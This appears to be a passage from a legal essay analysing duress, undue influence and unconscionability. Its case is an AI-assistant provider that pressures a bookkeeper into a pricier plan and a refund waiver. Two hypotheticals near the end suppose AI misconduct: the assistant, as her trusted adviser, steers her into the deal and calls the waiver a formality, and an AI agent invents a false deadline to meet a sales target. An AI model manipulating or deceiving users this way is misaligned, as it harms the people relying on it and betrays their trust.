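Like Oesterheld and colleagues, the American law professor Elhauge asks whether someone would have any reason to do what they threaten if they couldn't use it as leverage. If not, he calls the threat contrived. The provider still sells the assistant to new customers for £20, so it presumably had no reason to close her account except as leverage, which would make its threat contrived.

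### Duress in England

Because the provider could lawfully close the account on three days' notice, she would have to prove lawful act duress. If the contract had required thirty days' notice, the provider would have been threatening to break it. Her case would then resemble that of Kafco, which did not have to pay the haulier's higher price, and she would probably win.

She can probably show that she had no reasonable alternative. The provider would argue that she could have exported the most urgent records first, but in three days she could have exported only three-tenths of all her records. If every record brought in the same amount of work, refusing would have cost her 70% of £9,000, or £6,300, which is three times the cost of agreeing. Going to court for an emergency order would probably have cost more than the £2,100 at stake. Causation is even easier to show, since few people would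 pay six times the going price and give up £900 without some pressure.

The hard part is showing that the pressure was illegitimate. Lord Burrows would probably have said it was, because the provider knew it had no defence to the refund claim and so demanded the waiver in bad faith. He would also have asked whether the provider deliberately made her more vulnerable. She could point to the three-day limit on a ten-day export, but the provider might answer that every customer gets three days and that nobody looked at her calendar.

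Lord Hodge would probably have disagreed. He wrote in the UK Supreme Court's *Times Travel* judgment that the travel agent would have lost even if it had proved bad faith. An English trial judge has to follow the majority, so the bookkeeper would probably lose too. Her best reply is that Lord Hodge was discussing negotiations between businesses, and that a woman working alone on a £20 subscription is more like a consumer. But the travel agent was a small family firm, and its size did not help its case.

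### Duress in the United States

The same facts give her a better claim under the American Restatement. Their existing contract requires the provider to act in good faith, and using its power to close her account to avoid paying a debt it knows it owes would arguably be a breach. She could also argue that the exchange is unfair, because new customers pay a sixth of the price.

Judges may be less generous than the Restatement to people who claim duress. The Commercial Division Blog, which covers business litigation in New York, reports a decision that rejected a duress claim from a man who had signed a release, because threatening to use a legal right is not duress under New York law. A New York judge might therefore reject the duress claim here based on the clause that allows closure on three days' notice alone.

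The bookkeeper would also have to show that the provider caused her difficulty. The Wagner Law Group (2025) cites Judge Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago for this requirement. The tax authority set her deadline, but the provider chose the notice period and built the slow export. Without the short notice and the slow export, she could have met the deadline using another service.

### Undue influence and unconscionability

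She is unlikely to prove undue influence. She trusts the assistant that delivered the demand, but it was plainly a demand, and she had no reason to think the provider was looking after her interests. A claim of undue influence based on open pressure would add little to her claim of duress.

An American court might well find the agreement unconscionable. The bookkeeper had three days to decide, could not negotiate, and could not get her records out in time. To keep what she already had, she agreed to pay far more than new customers and gave up money the provider owed her. A more cautious court could strike out the waiver and leave the price alone. The provider's best argument is that, as a bookkeeper, she understood every figure in the demand, unlike Williams with her furniture contract.

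She would have a strong case in Canada, where extreme dependence can establish unequal bargaining power. In Australia, the *Amadio* principle would probably not help her, because the tenants of the fish and chip shop also gave up legal claims under pressure and lost their case.

England also has a doctrine of unconscionable bargains, but it is narrow. According to Lord Hodge's summary in *Times Travel*, the weaker party must be at a serious disadvantage through something like poverty, ignorance or lack of advice. The other party must exploit this in a morally culpable way, and the deal must be oppressive, not merely hard. He cited *Fry v Lane* (1888), in which the judge described how courts protect a poor and ignorant seller who accepts far too little without independent advice. The bookkeeper is neither poor nor ignorant. She might argue that she had no time to get advice, but unequal bargaining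 power is not enough, so she would probably lose.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the provider had given sixty days' notice and an instant export. Refusing would then cost £500, and the pressure would be £500 − £2,100 = −£1,600. She would refuse, so there would be no contract to undo. If she agreed anyway, she could not claim duress, even though the provider would be just as greedy and just as dishonest about the refund, because she had a reasonable alternative.

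If the notice were short again but the provider sincerely believed that she had used the service and was owed nothing, Lord Burrows and Lord Hodge would both reject her claim of duress. In the United States, she could no longer argue that the provider was dodging a debt it knew it owed, so she would have to rely mainly on the unfair price. Unconscionability depends less on the provider's honesty, but the waiver would look more reasonable because people often give up disputed claims to settle. If her claim had an even chance of success, it would be worth about £450 to her, not £900.

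If the assistant acts as her adviser, she may have a claim of undue influence. Suppose she asks it whether to accept, and it recommends the new plan and calls the waiver a formality. She has followed its advice about clients and deadlines for two years, so she could argue that she trusted it and that the provider must explain the deal. The provider would say that the deal needs no explanation, since anyone sensible would pay £2,100 to save £9,000. That defence is awkward because the provider created most of the £9,000 risk. A loyal adviser would also have told her that the refund was rightfully hers and that she should protest before agreeing. She would probably succeed if the court accepted that software can exercise undue influence on its provider's behalf.

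Finally, suppose nobody at the provider had decided to close her account, and an AI agent invented the three-day limit to meet a sales target. If she had refused, she would have kept the assistant at £20. Her simplest claim is then misrepresentation. English and American courts can release people from contracts they made because of a false statement about something important, even if whoever made the statement believed it. She would not need to prove what the agent or any employee knew to get out of the contract, but she would need to prove dishonesty to win damages for deceit.

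The invented limit would also strengthen her claim of duress in England. JD Supra's account of *Times Travel* gives a misleading act as an example of what the majority required in addition to bad faith. The provider could argue that a machine's mistake is less reprehensible than the shipowners' conduct in the *Cenk K*, but it would struggle to defend keeping her money after learning that the limit was false.

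The table marks as "disputed" the results on which lawyers could reasonably disagree:

| Facts | Duress, England | Duress, United States | Undue influence | Unconscionability, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Probably not (disputed) | Probably (disputed) | No | Probably, at least for the waiver (disputed) |
| Sixty days' notice and instant export | No | No | No | Probably not |
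| Provider sincerely disputes the refund | No | Probably not (disputed) | No | Perhaps, for the price (disputed) |
| Assistant recommends the plan as her trusted adviser | Probably not (disputed) | Probably (disputed) | Probably (disputed) | Probably (disputed) |
| Agent invents the deadline | Probably (disputed) | Probably | No | Probably (disputed) |

### Setting the contract aside

If she has a good claim of duress, she can rescind (set aside) the new contract by telling the provider clearly that she no longer accepts it. She would then owe no more payments under it, and her £900 claim would revive.

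She cannot return a month's use of an assistant, so the natural solution is to refund what she paid above the original price, as in *Austin v Loral*. She would get back £100 after one month, or £1,200 after a year. The provider might argue that the assistant was worth more than £20 a month, but the price it charges new customers would make that hard to prove.

English courts generally set aside a whole contract or none of it, so she could not keep a guaranteed year of service at £120 and cancel only the waiver. Rescission also would not entitle her to the assistant at £20 indefinitely, since the provider could still close her account on three days' notice. She therefore needs to get her records out before she objects to the contract.

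She would have just enough time to agree under protest, start the export at once, finish it on the tenth day and file the last returns on the eleventh. Then she could write to the provider and stop paying. The customers in the *Cenk K* also accepted the shipowners' terms under protest, explaining that the matter was urgent, and they kept their right to compensation. By the time she wrote, she would have paid £120, and the provider would have to decide whether to sue her for the remaining £1,320.

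### Losing the right to object

She must not wait long after that. In *North Ocean Shipping Co Ltd v Hyundai Construction Co Ltd* (1978), usually called *The Atlantic Baron*, a shipyard was building an oil tanker when the US dollar fell. The shipyard refused to deliver the ship unless the buyers paid 10% more. The buyers feared losing a profitable charter with Shell, so they agreed but reserved their rights. They made the payments without protest, took the ship in November 1974, and did not start a claim until the following July. The judge accepted that the shipyard had used economic duress, but held that the buyers had affirmed the new price by their conduct.

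The case shows that one email of protest may not be enough. If the bookkeeper had all her records by February and was still using the assistant without complaint in October, a judge could easily conclude that she had decided to keep the deal.

New York law is at least as strict. The Second Circuit's *Vkk Corporation v. National Football League* (2001) concerned Victor Kiam, who owned the New England Patriots. He needed to sell the team, but the league would not approve the sale unless he signed away all his legal claims against it. He did so three days before the sale closed and sued thirty months later. The court held that he had waited too long to claim duress, and noted that delays of only six months had defeated other claims. It reasoned that without such a rule, the weaker party could wait to see how a deal turned out before deciding whether to undo it.

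The court added that a person under economic duress usually knows it when she signs. The bookkeeper knows it, but someone under undue influence is much less likely to, and may think for years that he made his own decision.

Inexperience may not excuse a delay. In *Grullon v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (E.D.N.Y. 2020), a woman claimed that she had signed a release because the airline threatened to have her prosecuted. She argued that her lack of sophistication explained why she had waited ten months. The court accepted that such a threat could be duress, but held that she had lost her claim by waiting that long.

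Delay counts for less while the pressure continues. LexPlug's *Sosnoff v. Carter* summarises a New York decision that suspended the duty to act promptly during continuing duress. An older treatise reproduced in Chest of Books' *Sec 1623 Generally Duress Makes A Contract Voidable* applies the same principle to undue influence. If the bookkeeper's export kept failing, she could argue that she was still under pressure from the provider. Once she had the records and had met the deadline, she would no longer have that excuse. Someone who stayed under a companion's influence might have even longer to act.

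### Why she may never sue

The bookkeeper has £2,100 at stake. If she has a 40% chance of winning, her claim is worth £840 before she spends anything on it. English courts usually hear a claim of this size under the small claims procedure, in which the winner normally cannot recover lawyers' fees. A few hours of a solicitor's time could use up the £840, so she would probably have to argue her own case, on a point about which Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows disagreed.

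A consumer with less to lose has even less reason to sue. Kiener and Patterson point out that consumers typically do not know their rights, cannot afford lawyers, and reasonably think it impractical to sue a large company. Even if the law does not expect a consumer to go to court before she gives in, she may have to sue afterwards to get her money back.

This makes the demand profitable even if it is unlawful. Suppose the provider makes the same demand of 10,000 customers like the bookkeeper, and they all agree. It gains £21 million. If one in a hundred sues and half of those win, it repays £105,000, or 0.5% of what it gained. Rescission only makes the provider return the money, so it loses little by making the demand unless it also faces a fine or some other penalty.

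Public complaint can be cheaper than a lawsuit. After Hack Club published an open letter, heise online reported that Slack was reconsidering its offer. But Hack Club has a worldwide community to spread its complaint, while few people would notice a post by one bookkeeper, especially in the week before a tax deadline.

### Notice, export and time to cancel

It would be better to stop such demands from working. The variant with sixty days' notice and an instant export does this without requiring a judge to decide what the provider believed or what an assistant should cost. The notice matters too, because even an instant export is of limited use if she learns of the closure an hour before it happens. The notice should at least cover the time needed to export the records and set up a replacement, so three days is too short when the export takes ten.

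The EU's Data Act already contains a rule of this kind. It generally gives cloud customers at least thirty days to retrieve their data when they leave, though lawyers may dispute whether it covers a particular AI assistant. The Act does not apply in Britain, so it would not help the bookkeeper.

A cooling-off period, in which a customer can cancel without giving a reason, instead lets her agree, escape the immediate danger and then change her mind. Fourteen days would be long enough for her to export her records by the tenth day, file the returns on the eleventh and cancel on the twelfth, but a seven-day period would expire while the export was still running. Cancelling would also have to revive her refund claim, or the provider would keep £900 from a contract that had lasted less than two weeks.

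British consumers have fourteen days to cancel most contracts they make online, with exceptions for some digital products. The bookkeeper uses the assistant for work, so she is probably not a consumer under those rules. Extending the rules to people who work alone would be reasonable, since they click through the same screens as consumers and rarely have a lawyer to read the terms.

Such rules would need exceptions for fraud, because a provider may need to shut out a fraudster at once. They would also need a proper identity check before any export, because an instant export could help a thief who has broken into an account. Some customers would use a cooling-off period to get through a busy week and then leave, though the provider could charge them for the days they used.

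Longer notice would probably cost the provider little. If the assistant cost £30 a month to run, keeping the bookkeeper at £20 a month for another two months would lose the provider £20, whereas closing her account in three days would cost her £9,000.
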